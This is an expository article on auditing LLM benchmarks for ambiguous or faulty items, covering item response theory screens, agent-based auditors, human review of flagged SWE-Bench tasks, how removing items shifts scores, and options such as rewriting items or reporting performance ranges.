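High agreement between judges is weaker evidence that an item is clear. If every trial summary of the bus report has fewer than 40 words, judges will agree perfectly about length without having to decide whether the opening line counts toward it. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that their software assumes well-designed rubrics. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

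### Clear instructions and natural ones

Real users don't spell out every requirement, so a benchmark of fully explicit instructions may favor models that follow wording literally and fail to test whether they can work out what a person wants. *LexInstructEval* (2025) builds its instructions from templates such as "The response must contain exactly 5 sentences", and expert reviewers make sure that each one states all its requirements. This makes grading fairer, but a model could score well without inferring anything from context.

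Removing unclear items also changes what the benchmark represents. More than half of the questions in Su and Cardie's sample were ambiguous, and AmbigQA takes its questions from an existing collection not designed to be ambiguous. Wen and colleagues kept 3,978 of about 24,600 instructions after several filters, including a manual check for ambiguous, unreasonable or inconsistent constraints. Such filtering suits a test of judges, but it could remove some of the most important requests from a test of how well models serve ordinary users.

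People often reply that the rubric can be explicit while the instruction stays natural. The nut-allergy item works this way. The model has to make an inference that all competent readers would make. RIFT allows for this by not counting a requirement as rigid if a reader could reasonably infer it from the prompt.

The reply fails for the original bus instruction because people who see only the instruction can reasonably disagree about which limit applies. A more precise rubric would make the judge's verdicts consistent, but the model would still have to guess the limit. To check whether an instruction is clear, the author can ask people who have not seen the rubric to restate what it requires. If they all infer the same requirement, the instruction can stay as it is. If they infer different ones, the author has to change the instruction or let the rubric accept each reasonable reading.

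Clarifying an instruction can take only a few extra words. The repaired bus instruction has 15 words instead of 13 and still sounds like something a user would write. In the three sets of programming tasks that Yang, Hu and colleagues used, the ambiguous versions were on average only 0.6 to 2.9% shorter than the clear ones. That comparison covers one planted ambiguity at a time, and removing every possible ambiguity would take many more words. But the item's author only needs to confirm or rule out readings that a competent user might hold and that could change a verdict.

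Adding detail to a rubric can also reduce a judge's agreement with human raters. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found that examples and added context tended to bring judges closer to human raters in essay scoring and instruction following, while more complex criteria tended to do the opposite. The effect also depended on the judge. When the researchers added context and three examples to a rubric for essay organisation, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.497 to 0.544, but Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.547 to 0.529. Anyone who adds a clarification should therefore test it with the judge that will do the grading.

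## How existing test sets are audited

Once a benchmark is in use, evaluators can examine the responses and verdicts of many models, which were not available when its authors checked the drafts. Auditors search these records, the benchmark's own files, or both for faulty items. Reading every item closely is slow, so most audits first flag suspicious items and then have people review some of them.

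Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, and recall is the share of all faulty items that the audit flagged. If an audit flags 40 of a benchmark's 200 items and reviewers confirm that 30 of those are faulty, precision is 75%. To estimate recall, the reviewers also have to check some of the 160 unflagged items. If they check 40 and find two faulty ones, there are probably about eight among the 160, and recall is about 30/38, or 79%. Audits often skip this check, so their precision is usually better known than their recall.

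### Statistical screening

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for items that strong models fail more often than weak ones. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's properties from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They used the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test judges by having the model pick the best of several responses, and a label records which choice counts as correct.

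The probability that a model with ability θ gives the labelled answer is

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The parameter b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A very weak model gives the labelled answer with probability c, and a very strong one with probability d.

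For a sound item with four options, c might be 0.25 and d might be 1. With a = 2 and b = 0, a weak model (θ = −2) gives the labelled answer 26% of the time and a strong one (θ = 2) 99%. If the label is wrong, strong models avoid it, so with d = 0 the probability of giving the labelled answer falls from 25% for the weak model to less than 1% for the strong one.

Land and Bikel fitted both kinds of curve to each item and compared them:

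Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

A curve that fits the observed answers better has a higher average log-likelihood, ℓ. If Δℓ is positive, the falling curve fits better and the item is flagged. Difficulty alone should not cause a flag, because strong models still do better than weak ones on a hard item with a correct label.

The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it could analyse. Among the 200 with the highest Δℓ, 95% had a wrong label, not counting items that had no single right answer. Among all 874, 81% had either a wrong label or no single right answer. GPT-5.4 made these assessments after reading strong models' arguments for and against each label. This check is not fully independent of the screen, which selects items whose labels strong models reject. Dropping GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of items, but Land and Bikel acknowledge that the models may share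 biases. Much of the signal is also available without the theory, since ranking items by how often the ten strongest models reject the label gave a precision of 91.5% in the top 200.

#### Letter versus spirit

Many of the wrong labels were "letter-vs.-spirit" failures, in which the response labelled as better met a surface constraint but a rejected response did more of what the user wanted. In a version of the bus item, for example, a program might choose a 45-word response with three bullets of nonsense over an accurate 51-word summary.

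PreciseIF is an instruction-following subset in which a program determined which one of four responses met a constraint. The screen flagged 23 of its 112 items, or 21%, the second-highest rate among the 32 subsets. Some of those labels may be right, however, because the models were prompted to consider helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail as well as instruction-following. A strong model could therefore choose a response that broke the constraint but was otherwise better. If the subset is meant to test only the constraint, the program's label is correct and the model applied a different standard.

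#### What the screen misses

The method flags an item based on how verdicts change with model ability. If strong and weak models both split evenly over the word limit in the bus item, the curve is flat, the two fits are about equally good, and Δℓ is close to zero. In the study, items with no single right answer clustered near the bottom of the flagged list. The method is therefore better at finding wrong answer keys than at finding ambiguity.

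The screen can also flag sound items. In GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it flagged six of 165 items, apparently because strong models converged on a tempting wrong option while weak ones guessed. It may also flag items that measure more than one ability. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (September 2026) estimates several abilities at once, and found that models with stronger general reasoning scored lower on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge. This pattern is expected because WMDP counts refusing or failing to provide the knowledge as the desired response. A screen that assumed a single ability could mistake the pattern for hundreds of wrong labels.

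The method needs a fairly large group of models. Precision among the top 100 items was 98% with all 114 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. Song and Park (2026) needed only three small models for a different screen, described in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*. They replaced the wrong options in multiple-choice questions with city names and flagged questions that models still got wrong. Because the replacement can cause a failure, they treat the flags only as candidates for human review. The method can't be used on open-ended items such as the bus summary.

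### Agents that read the task files

A language model can search an item's files for the fault that a statistical flag does not identify. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, a tool that gives a model a task's instruction, reference solution and grading script, along with the set-up of the computer on which the task runs. The model compares them and merges any findings that a single fix would resolve.

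Tu and colleagues audited ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its authors and nine outside experts had already reviewed. The audit found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors then confirmed. In one task, the instruction asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure, but the grading script searched for the drug name "Foscarnet", so answers in the requested format failed. The instruction and the script each look reasonable alone, which is probably why the earlier reviews missed the fault. Auditing 50 tasks with five models cost less than $15.

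Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, applied the idea on a much larger scale. Their tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses two agents. The first downloads a benchmark and locates the instruction, expected answer and grading code for each task. The second, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7 in the main study, opens those files and reports faults in the instruction, the computing environment or the grading, with evidence and a suggested fix. It reads only the task's definition in static mode, but in trajectory mode it also reads recorded attempts at the task and their test results.

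To rate a fault, the auditor imagines giving only the prompt to five experienced developers and asks whether most of them would write a solution that passes the tests. A fault is major if expertise can't make up for the missing information, or if the tests check for something other than what the prompt requests. In one such task, the prompt requests a virtual machine that accepts keyboard input from a program, but the test connects only through a file path that the prompt doesn't mention. A fault is minor if a competent developer could work out the expected solution with some effort, although others might choose a reasonable interpretation that fails the tests. The auditor doesn't count difficulty as a fault if the prompt is clear.

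On this scale, the original bus instruction would probably have only a minor fault, since many readers would interpret it as the judge does and the rest would choose another sensible reading. The count of major faults may therefore leave out a good deal of ordinary ambiguity.

The static audit of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The share with major faults ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. Wang and colleagues attribute the high rates mainly to complicated environments and grading. About half of the faults in safety benchmarks were grading faults, which included unreliable judges.

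The tool audited a sample of 100 to 500 tasks from most large benchmarks, so the overall rate of 25.7% describes the audited tasks, not every task in the 168 benchmarks. A fault in a shared grading script can affect every task that uses it. The tool reported major faults in more than 95% of the sampled tasks from ClinBench, BenchmarkCards and PrefCleanBench, which could reflect a shared fault or a misunderstanding by the agent. Excluding all three lowers the overall rate only to 24.6%.

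#### How often the auditor is right

Wang and colleagues had people review some of the tool's findings, and compared its findings with faults that other experts had found independently. In the table, the strict figures count only findings that match what the reviewers or the other experts identified. The partial figures also count findings that were partly right.

| Check | Number | Strict | Partial |
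|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: major findings, static mode | 56 findings | 73% | 91% |
| Precision: minor findings, static mode | 30 findings | 63% | 83% |
| Precision: major findings on SWE-bench Verified, trajectory mode | 25 findings | 92% | 96% |
| Recall: maintainers' fixes to Terminal-Bench 2, trajectory mode | 21 faults | 67% | 81% |
| Recall: experts' revisions to BIXBench | 24 faults | 63% | 79% |

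The 56 major findings came from 12 well-known benchmarks. With a sample of this size, strict precision could plausibly be from 60% to 83%, and it may differ on the other 156 benchmarks. It would therefore be wrong to treat all 25.7% as confirmed. Multiplying 25.7% by 0.73 gives about 19%, but this is probably too low, because the affected tasks had 1.6 major findings on average and one correct finding is enough for a task to count as faulty.

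The strongest evidence comes from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, because its maintainers proposed their fixes without knowing about the audit. Those fixes addressed 21 relevant faults in 18 tasks. The auditor identified 14 of them exactly and three more in part. One fault it missed was a hidden requirement. The grader checked that a database file was unchanged, but the prompt did not forbid changing it.

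The maintainers' list was also incomplete. The auditor found major faults in seven tasks that the fixes did not change, and reviewers fully agreed with eight of its 11 findings on those tasks. The 67% is therefore recall of only the faults that the maintainers knew about, and recall of all the faults in Terminal-Bench 2 is unknown.

Combining several models can increase recall. On BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, BenchGuard identified 54% of the 24 known faults with Claude Opus 4.6 alone and 83% with five models together. Adding models also produces more findings to check. Tu and colleagues warn that the share of findings matching the known faults isn't true precision, because an unmatched finding may be a fault the experts overlooked.

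### People who review the flags

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Each of its 731 public tasks requires a model to add or change a feature in existing software, and hidden tests check the result. An automated filter analyzed the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks.

The flagged tasks then went through two reviews. In one, agents inspected the software and ran tests several times before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and judged it before seeing the automated analysis. They classified 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use it.

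The share of tasks found to be broken depends heavily on what counts as broken. Auto Benchmark Audit examined the same 731 tasks in static mode and found major faults in 85 (11.6%) and only minor faults in another 142 (19.4%). Counting both gives 31%, close to OpenAI's estimate, but the two audits may have flagged different tasks.

Models can still pass some "broken" tasks. The best model had already scored 80.3%, but the highest possible score would be 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed requirements missing from the prompt, or submitted incomplete work that weak tests accepted. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent review.

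Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. If 5% of those were also broken, the engineers' count would rise from 249 to about 271, or 37% of all tasks. The reviews could also have overestimated the problem, because people who receive only flagged tasks may expect to find faults. OpenAI reduced this risk by hiding the automated analysis at first. Including some unflagged tasks would have reduced it further and provided an estimate of the filter's recall.

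The choice of tasks matters even more when an audit begins with failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the o3 model did not solve them consistently. It found material problems in 59.4% of them. That rate applies only to the tasks o3 had trouble with, and the roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark.

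### Audits of judged instruction-following sets

Wang and colleagues excluded benchmarks with inherently subjective grading because their auditor compares the instruction with a test, a reference answer or another fixed standard. They also dropped the general text category, which included instruction following, because it overlapped with other categories. The rates they report therefore don't transfer directly to instruction-following test sets scored by LLM judges.

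The sample includes one instruction-following set, AgentIF. The auditor examined 200 of its tasks and reported major faults in 93, only minor faults in 63, and none in the other 44. This result is worrying, but AgentIF was not among the 12 benchmarks whose findings people reviewed.

Human checks of benchmarks that use judges and rubrics are smaller and report much lower rates of ambiguity. *TraceDance* (2026) describes a system that builds tests of agents' behaviour from records of real use. Two annotators scored 84 test cases and could tag defects in the rubrics. They tagged ambiguous wording five times, in at most 6% of the cases. In *SCICONVBENCH*, the annotator marked five cases as ambiguous in a subset of 80, also about 6%. The judge and the annotator differed systematically only where the rubric was ambiguous.

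Both figures are probably too low. The tags in *TraceDance* were optional, and *SCICONVBENCH* had a single annotator for the subset, who may have missed some alternative interpretations. The gap between 6% and AgentIF's rate also reflects different definitions, since the agent looked for every kind of fault.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) uses a more thorough design. Two groups each labelled the whole benchmark without seeing the other's labels or any judge's verdict. Annotators had to flag ambiguous rubrics for clarification instead of guessing. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the rubrics (kappa 0.81). The work took about 500 hours, which would cost about $24,500 at the paper's reference wage, so few benchmark authors are likely to repeat it for every release.

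Code checkers are easier to audit because each one applies the same rule to every response. Dong and colleagues, who corrected faulty IFEval items, found a prompt that required the symbol "#" at least four times, although the checking code could count only letters. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) compared 19 checkers with labels that people had assigned without seeing the checkers' results. After one bug fix, 18 matched the labels exactly. The other, which checks whether a response names at least two sources, wrongly failed three of 15 responses. Some of the exact matches rest on only 15 labels, and a checker that erred on 18% of responses would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of matching all 15.

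LLM judges can screen test sets for faulty items. For *Jais 3* (2026), a family of Arabic language models, the developers had three LLM judges inspect 15 Arabic benchmark sets and removed the 5.3% of items that all three flagged. One answer key gave the number of NATO members as 15, although there are now 32. Another item had three equally plausible options but accepted only one. Requiring all three judges to agree protects sound items but leaves more faulty ones in place. If each judge independently caught 70% of the faults, all three would flag only 34% of them (0.7³). The developers were filtering tests on which they would report their own models' scores, but they published the discarded items, so other people can check whether the removals were fair.

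### Why scores rise when flagged items are removed

Wang and colleagues recalculated public leaderboards without the tasks that their auditor had flagged in trajectory mode. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading system's score rose from 79.2% to 84.1% when they removed tasks with major faults, and to 90.8% when they also removed tasks with minor faults. Average scores also rose on the other four benchmarks they tested, by as much as 13 points on DABstep, a set of data-analysis tasks. These increases do not by themselves show that the old scores were too low.

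The rise alone doesn't support that conclusion. Let S be a model's original score, q the share of items removed and f the model's pass rate on the removed items. Then

new score = (S − qf) / (1 − q)

The new score is higher whenever the model did worse on the removed items than on the benchmark as a whole (f < S). Removing faulty items can have this effect, but so can removing sound items that are hard.

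Suppose a benchmark has 200 sound items and a model passes 140 of them, for a score of 70%. An auditor who mistakes difficulty for bad wording flags 30 of the 60 failures and ten of the passes. Removing those 40 items raises the score by 11 points, to 81% (130 of 160), even though all 40 were sound.

On SWE-bench Verified, the filtered scores move in steps of about a quarter of a percentage point, which implies that about 400 of the 500 tasks remained. The leading system must have passed about a third of the removed tasks, compared with 91% of the tasks that remained. In static mode, without seeing any attempts, the auditor had flagged only 57 tasks. Reading the attempts may have revealed real faults that the files did not show, and the high precision in trajectory mode supports this. It may also have made the auditor more suspicious of tasks that agents failed.

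Wang and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked the flags against the agents' results. On most of the benchmarks they compared, trajectory mode flagged about as many passed tasks as static mode did, or more, so the auditor was not simply treating every failure as a fault. But it could still have flagged failures more readily than passes, or mistaken hard tasks for unclear ones.

Changes in ranking need similar caution. After the broader filter, one system on SWE-bench Verified rose eight places and another fell eight, but the systems ranked fourth to fifteenth on the filtered list were within 0.8 points of one another, or about three tasks.

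#### Controls

The simplest control is to remove the same number of items at random as the audit flagged. Removing 100 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks at random would change the leading score by less than two points in about 95% of cases. Removing the flagged tasks changed it by 11.6 points, so they were clearly harder for the system than typical tasks, though this control can't show why.

A better comparison is to remove unflagged items that are as difficult as the flagged ones. If the evaluator measures difficulty by the pass rates of the models on the leaderboard, removing either set will necessarily raise the average score by the same amount, so the comparison can show only whether the flagged items affect the ranking more than other hard items do. To test whether the rise is evidence of faults, the evaluator needs a separate measure of difficulty, such as the time an expert would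 need. If removing unflagged items that are equally difficult by that measure raises scores just as much, the rise is not evidence that the flagged items are faulty.

Reviewers should receive a mix of flagged and unflagged items, including some that models passed and some that models failed. They should not see the auditor's explanations or know which items were flagged or how models did on them. The share of unflagged items they call faulty then shows how often they would find fault with any item.

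Auditing passed items matters because faults can also raise scores. If a judge applies the bus item's word limit to each bullet, it will pass three 30-word bullets that a reader who applies the limit to the total would reject. An audit that starts from failures will miss that verdict. Removing only the faults that lower scores therefore makes the scores too high.

Even a confirmed fault does not prove that a particular response deserved to pass, so someone still has to regrade it.

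#### A score with several causes

The CORE-Bench team did regrade responses. The benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. Most of that increase came from moving the model to different agent software, Claude Code, which raised the score to 78%. Nicholas Carlini, who was not part of the team, had pointed out grading errors that affected eight tasks. The team manually checked the model's responses to these tasks and accepted them all. It also removed a ninth task because the data it needed was no longer online. These corrections raised the score from 78% to 95%.

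Some of the eight tasks were underspecified, so the grader had rejected valid interpretations. On others, it had penalised tiny rounding differences. Ambiguity alone therefore can't explain the 17-point gain.

The two steps also can't be treated as independent. Regrading the original 42% run might have added much less than 17 points, because a weaker agent produces fewer correct answers for the grader to reject. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and few got far enough for the grading errors to matter. An audit can therefore become outdated even if nobody changes the benchmark.

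### Errors in the audit itself

An audit can be wrong even when its numbers look normal. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe mistakes in their own audit of five safety benchmarks, which used two small models. They changed the wording or content of each item and checked whether the model's score changed when it should.

They found five kinds of failure:

- Some changes never reached the model. The software wrote new answer labels into a field that the scoring program did not read, so the model saw the original text every time.
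- A program that extracted answers from free text could read only 44% of one model's responses and counted the rest as wrong.
- Some scoring programs did not follow the benchmark's own rules. A score of 0.99 on a test of stereotypes looked like near-perfect fairness but meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype.
- A faulty calculation treated the original and changed versions of an item as unrelated, which distorted the margin of error.
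- One measure rewarded large changes in a model's answers, even on a benchmark where a fair model should give the same answer.

The first error would be easy to mistake for a good result, because a score that never changes looks stable. Another error appeared while Li and colleagues were fixing the first. A new scoring program checked only the model's 50 most likely next words and chose the more common label when neither permitted answer was among them. The measured effect of rewording was then exactly zero, and they noticed the problem only when they inspected the underlying probabilities.

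This single case study covered one type of audit, so it can't show how common such errors are. Agent audits have similar weak points. If the first agent in Auto Benchmark Audit links a task to the wrong grading script, the second may convincingly report a mismatch that does not exist. Checking the original files would expose the error, but a reviewer who reads only the auditor's explanation could miss it.

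Li and colleagues recommend publishing a record of every error found during an audit, including how it affected the results and whether a repair introduced it. An evaluator can also test an audit on items with known faults. For the bus item, the evaluator would submit both the original and the repaired wording, each with its own rubric. An audit that flags neither version misses this kind of ambiguity, and one that flags both may be flagging word limits in general.

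## What to do with an ambiguous item

When an audit confirms that an item is ambiguous, the benchmark's author has six main options. These options can produce different verdicts on the same response, and the resulting scores mean different things. The table applies each option to the 51-word bus summary, which has an opening line and 44 words of bullets.

| Option | Verdict on the 51-word summary | What the score then measures |
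|---|---|---|
| Delete the item | none | Performance on the remaining items |
| Rewrite the instruction and rubric | needs a new response | Performance on a slightly different task |
| Tell only the judge to count every word | fail | Skill, plus luck in guessing the judge's reading |
| Tell the judge and the model | needs a new response | Skill at following a stated reading |
| Accept any reasonable reading | pass | Ability to satisfy at least one sensible reading |
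| Report a range | fail to pass | Skill, and how far the score depends on the reading |

The author could clarify an ambiguous instruction for the model without rewriting the item by putting one note in front of every prompt, for instance that word limits cover the whole reply.

### Deleting it

Deleting an ambiguous item is easy and requires no new responses, but it changes what the benchmark covers. In their 2024 framework, Guerdan and colleagues reject deletion as a general solution because many questions about safety and harm are inherently subjective, and evaluators still need to test models on them.

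Dropping items can also change the ranking of models. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, used language models to look for badly written questions in 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. When they dropped every question with at least two writing errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first among ten tested models, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. On random subsets of the same size, the only change was that those two models swapped places. The errors included unclear wording but also problems such as implausible wrong options, so ambiguity may not be the main cause.

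Anyone who deletes items should report the number of items before and after. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found that the official scoring program for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, accidentally left out every question for which a model had submitted no valid answer. Gemma 4 31B had answered only 232 of the 285 questions and scored 58.0%. Counting the missing answers as wrong lowered its score to 47.2% and moved it from second place to third among three models.

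### Fixing only the judge's reading

If the author tells the judge to count the opening line but doesn't tell the model, the judge's verdicts become repeatable, but a model that sensibly applied the limit only to the bullets still fails.

An extreme version of this appears in Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, who deliberately graded AI agents on requirements that the agents had not seen. They took 48 tasks and made six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. The grader always checked the original task. Five models, each running in four kinds of agent software, produced these averages:

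| Version of the task | Finished the work | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

In one task with an ambiguous goal, a request for a suitable summary replaced a request for a file's line count, so an agent that wrote a good summary without the line count would fail. With the constraints missing, agents finished the work as often as before, but no run passed. This shows how much an incomplete request can harm a user who has unstated requirements. The 0% pass rate doesn't measure the agents' ability to follow instructions. Some of the hidden constraints may have been ones a careful agent should guess, such as staying away from credentials, but the scoring doesn't distinguish those from constraints nobody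 could guess.

*LHAW* uses a judge to identify and drop variants in which removing a detail has turned the request into a different but valid one. For example, if "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", an agent that lists everyone has fulfilled the new request. In one of the paper's three source benchmarks, 18 of 233 variants were of this kind.

### Telling the model as well

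Stating the intended reading to both the model and the judge removes the unfairness, provided that every tested system receives the same information. The unfairness can arise in RuleArena Airline, a set of 300 problems about ticket prices and baggage fees, because its rules let some bags travel free but don't specify which ones. In a case that Xiao and Cai examined, one choice of free bags gives a total of $1,019 and another gives $949, the total in the benchmark's answer key.

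Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, found that 94 of the 300 problems had two or three answers that fit the rules. Their system uses a language model to extract the facts and a logic program to calculate the fee, and they told the program to choose the answer with the lowest fee. The models they compared it with received the benchmark's original prompts, which don't mention that goal. With GPT-OSS-120B, their system scored 100% and the ordinary prompt scored 38%.

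The extra information can explain only part of that gap. If each permitted answer gives a different total, a solver that applied every rule correctly and chose at random among the permitted answers would match the key on average on 206 + 64/2 + 30/3 = 248 problems, or 83%. The prompted models must therefore have made many other mistakes. A fair comparison would still have given every system the cheapest-answer rule.

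### Rewriting it

Rewriting an ambiguous item addresses the cause of the ambiguity without dropping the item, but the rewritten item needs the same checks as a new one. Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen-235B questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with a list of each question's flaws, and asked them to correct the questions. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%. However, 56 to 68% of the rewritten questions had a new flaw, and only 26 to 32% had no flaws.

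Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, point out that language models also checked the repairs, so these figures don't establish what experts would think of them. The best checker's kappa with human annotators was only 0.53, and some of the "new" flaws may be false alarms. Their review also includes a small study with expert ratings, in which an automatic system revised 20 economics questions. Of these, 17 came out free of flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content.

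Repairs can create the kind of ambiguity they are meant to remove. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the exam set MMLU, and its developers had language models write extra wrong options. BenchMarker estimates that 10% of questions in MMLU and 22% in MMLU-Pro have more than one correct answer. In one physics question, the correct answer is that an element's atomic number changes by "zero", and an added "wrong" option is "does not change".

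### Performance intervals

An author who can't settle on one reading of an item may accept several. Guerdan and colleagues' 2024 framework defines an item's valid response set as every response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. Their example is the question of whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take "Cheesehead" as a friendly name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may recognise a wartime slur, so the valid response set contains both "yes" and "no".

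In this framework, a model's true performance is the probability that its response is in the set of valid responses. Scoring against a single gold label gives a lower figure because it rejects some acceptable answers. On simulated data, the underestimate grew with the share of items that had more than one correct answer.

Finding the valid response set for every item can take too much work, so Guerdan and colleagues propose intervals that need less information. The arithmetic is simple if the gold label is always one of the acceptable answers. Suppose a model matches the gold label on 75 of 100 items.

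- The *prevalence bound* needs only an estimate of how many items have several correct answers. If 20 do, up to 20 of the model's 25 mismatches could be acceptable, and its true performance is between 75% and 95%.
- The *partition bound* also needs to know which items they are. If only eight of the 25 mismatches are on those 20 items, the interval shrinks to 75–83%.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest treating items with low agreement among raters as indeterminate. This is only a rough guide, because raters can agree on one verdict even when another is also acceptable.

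Their framework covers tasks with a fixed list of answers, so it doesn't apply directly to a written summary. An evaluator can adapt it by asking for a verdict on each response under each reasonable reading. The range then runs from the share of responses that pass on every reading to the share that pass on at least one. If 70 of 100 responses pass on every reading, 12 pass on some readings only and 18 pass on none, the model scores

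70/100 = 70% to (70 + 12)/100 = 82%

The top of the range is the score from accepting any reasonable reading. A response should earn that credit only if it meets every requirement under the same reading. Suppose a user asks for three bullets and adds "keep it under 50 words and end it with a question". If a response meets the word limit only when "it" means the bullets, and ends with a question only when "it" means the whole reply, it should not earn the credit, because neither reading satisfies both requirements.

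Calling the top figure "true performance" also assumes that every reasonable reading deserves full credit. If a survey finds that, averaged across the 12 disputed responses, three quarters of users read the item in a way that makes the response pass, the expected score is 70 + 0.75 × 12 = 79%. This is probably the best single number for a benchmark meant to represent ordinary users, but it requires surveying users about each disputed item.

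The range reflects uncertainty about which reading is right, so it isn't a confidence interval. Sampling 100 items adds sampling error of about 9 points either way at the low end of the range and 8 at the high end.

### When two ranges overlap

It is tempting to call two models tied whenever their ranges overlap. That is too hasty, because both models face the same reading of each item. Here each disputed item has a strict and a loose reading, and a response that passes the strict one also passes the loose one:

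| | Strict readings throughout | Loose readings throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Model K | 70% | 82% |
| Model L | 75% | 79% |
| Model M | 67% | 78% |

K and L swap places between the two columns, so their order is undecided. K's range overlaps with M's, but K leads M in both columns. Whether K leads under every combination of readings depends on which items each model passes only under the loose reading. If M's 11 extra passes are on items where K also gains a pass, K is always at least 3 points ahead. If K gains nothing on those 11 items, an evaluator could read them loosely and the rest strictly, and M would lead by 78% to 70%.

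For n items, with a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, K's smallest possible lead is

smallest lead = (1/n) × Σ min(K's verdict − M's verdict)

where the minimum is over the readings of each item. K is ahead on every reading only if this is above zero. The test that Pan and colleagues use for unspecified weights works the same way. If an application needs a winner anyway, they recommend stating the extra assumption that decides it. Such decisions are somewhat less safe. On a set of human ratings called HUMAINE, added assumptions about the weights settled another 2.5% of comparisons. The results disagreed with the rater's overall preference in 3.9% of the newly settled cases, compared with 0.9% where one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

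### Two published revisions

Anyone revising a benchmark needs to know whether the old responses are still usable. Xiao and Cai, who audited nine benchmarks in which models apply written policies, distinguish two kinds of fault. A fault in the answer key or scoring program changes only the score, so an evaluator can regrade the saved responses. A fault in the text given to the model can change the model's decision, so testing a correction requires new responses.

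Two of the corrections changed only the scoring. In a set of tax problems, the form requires entering zero if a subtotal is negative, but the program that produced the answer key skipped that step. Restoring it changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key. On the same saved responses, Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from 209 correct to 224, GPT-6 Luna from 241 to 261 and Gemma from 195 to 220. In another set of tax questions, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. Correcting that and a separate fault in how it handled zero raised the three models from 8 or 9 correct answers out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

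To measure the effect on decisions, Xiao and Cai used 69 bankruptcy problems whose prompts include some amounts as already solved steps. Some of those amounts were too low under the assumptions of the experiment. They generated new responses with the published amounts, with corrected ones and with none:

| Model | Published amounts | Corrected amounts | No amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 68 | 69 |
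| GPT-6 Luna | 66 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 64 | 69 |

The faulty amounts clearly misled Haiku. The changes for the other two models are small enough to be chance, since each model answered each problem only once per condition. Most of these faults are errors rather than ambiguities, but the same distinction applies to ambiguous items. If the bus item's author decides that only the bullets count and changes the rubric, the existing 51-word summary can be rescored, but if the author changes the instruction, every model has to write a new summary.

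Scale's update to MultiChallenge, which Gupta and Siegel announced in March 2026, is harder to interpret because the judge and the items changed together. Scale reviewed every task and revised about 54, a fifth of the original 273. Some revisions tightened the yes/no question that the judge answers, and others removed cases where several responses could plausibly be correct.

Either the new judge or the revised items could alone explain the rise of more than 5 percentage points in human–judge agreement. If the new judge did no better on the unrevised items, agreement on the 54 revised ones would have had to rise by about 25 points, which is possible because Scale chose those items for their ambiguity. If the revisions had no effect, the new judge would have had to match people on about 14 more items in every 273, which is also plausible. To separate the two effects, Scale would need four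 agreement rates, one for each judge on each version of the items, with new human verdicts wherever the question had changed.

Higher agreement also doesn't show that the revised items are fairer to the tested models, which never see the judge's question. Where Scale changed only that question, the revision is fair if the conversation already implied the stricter requirement, as the nut allergy implies a ban on nuts.

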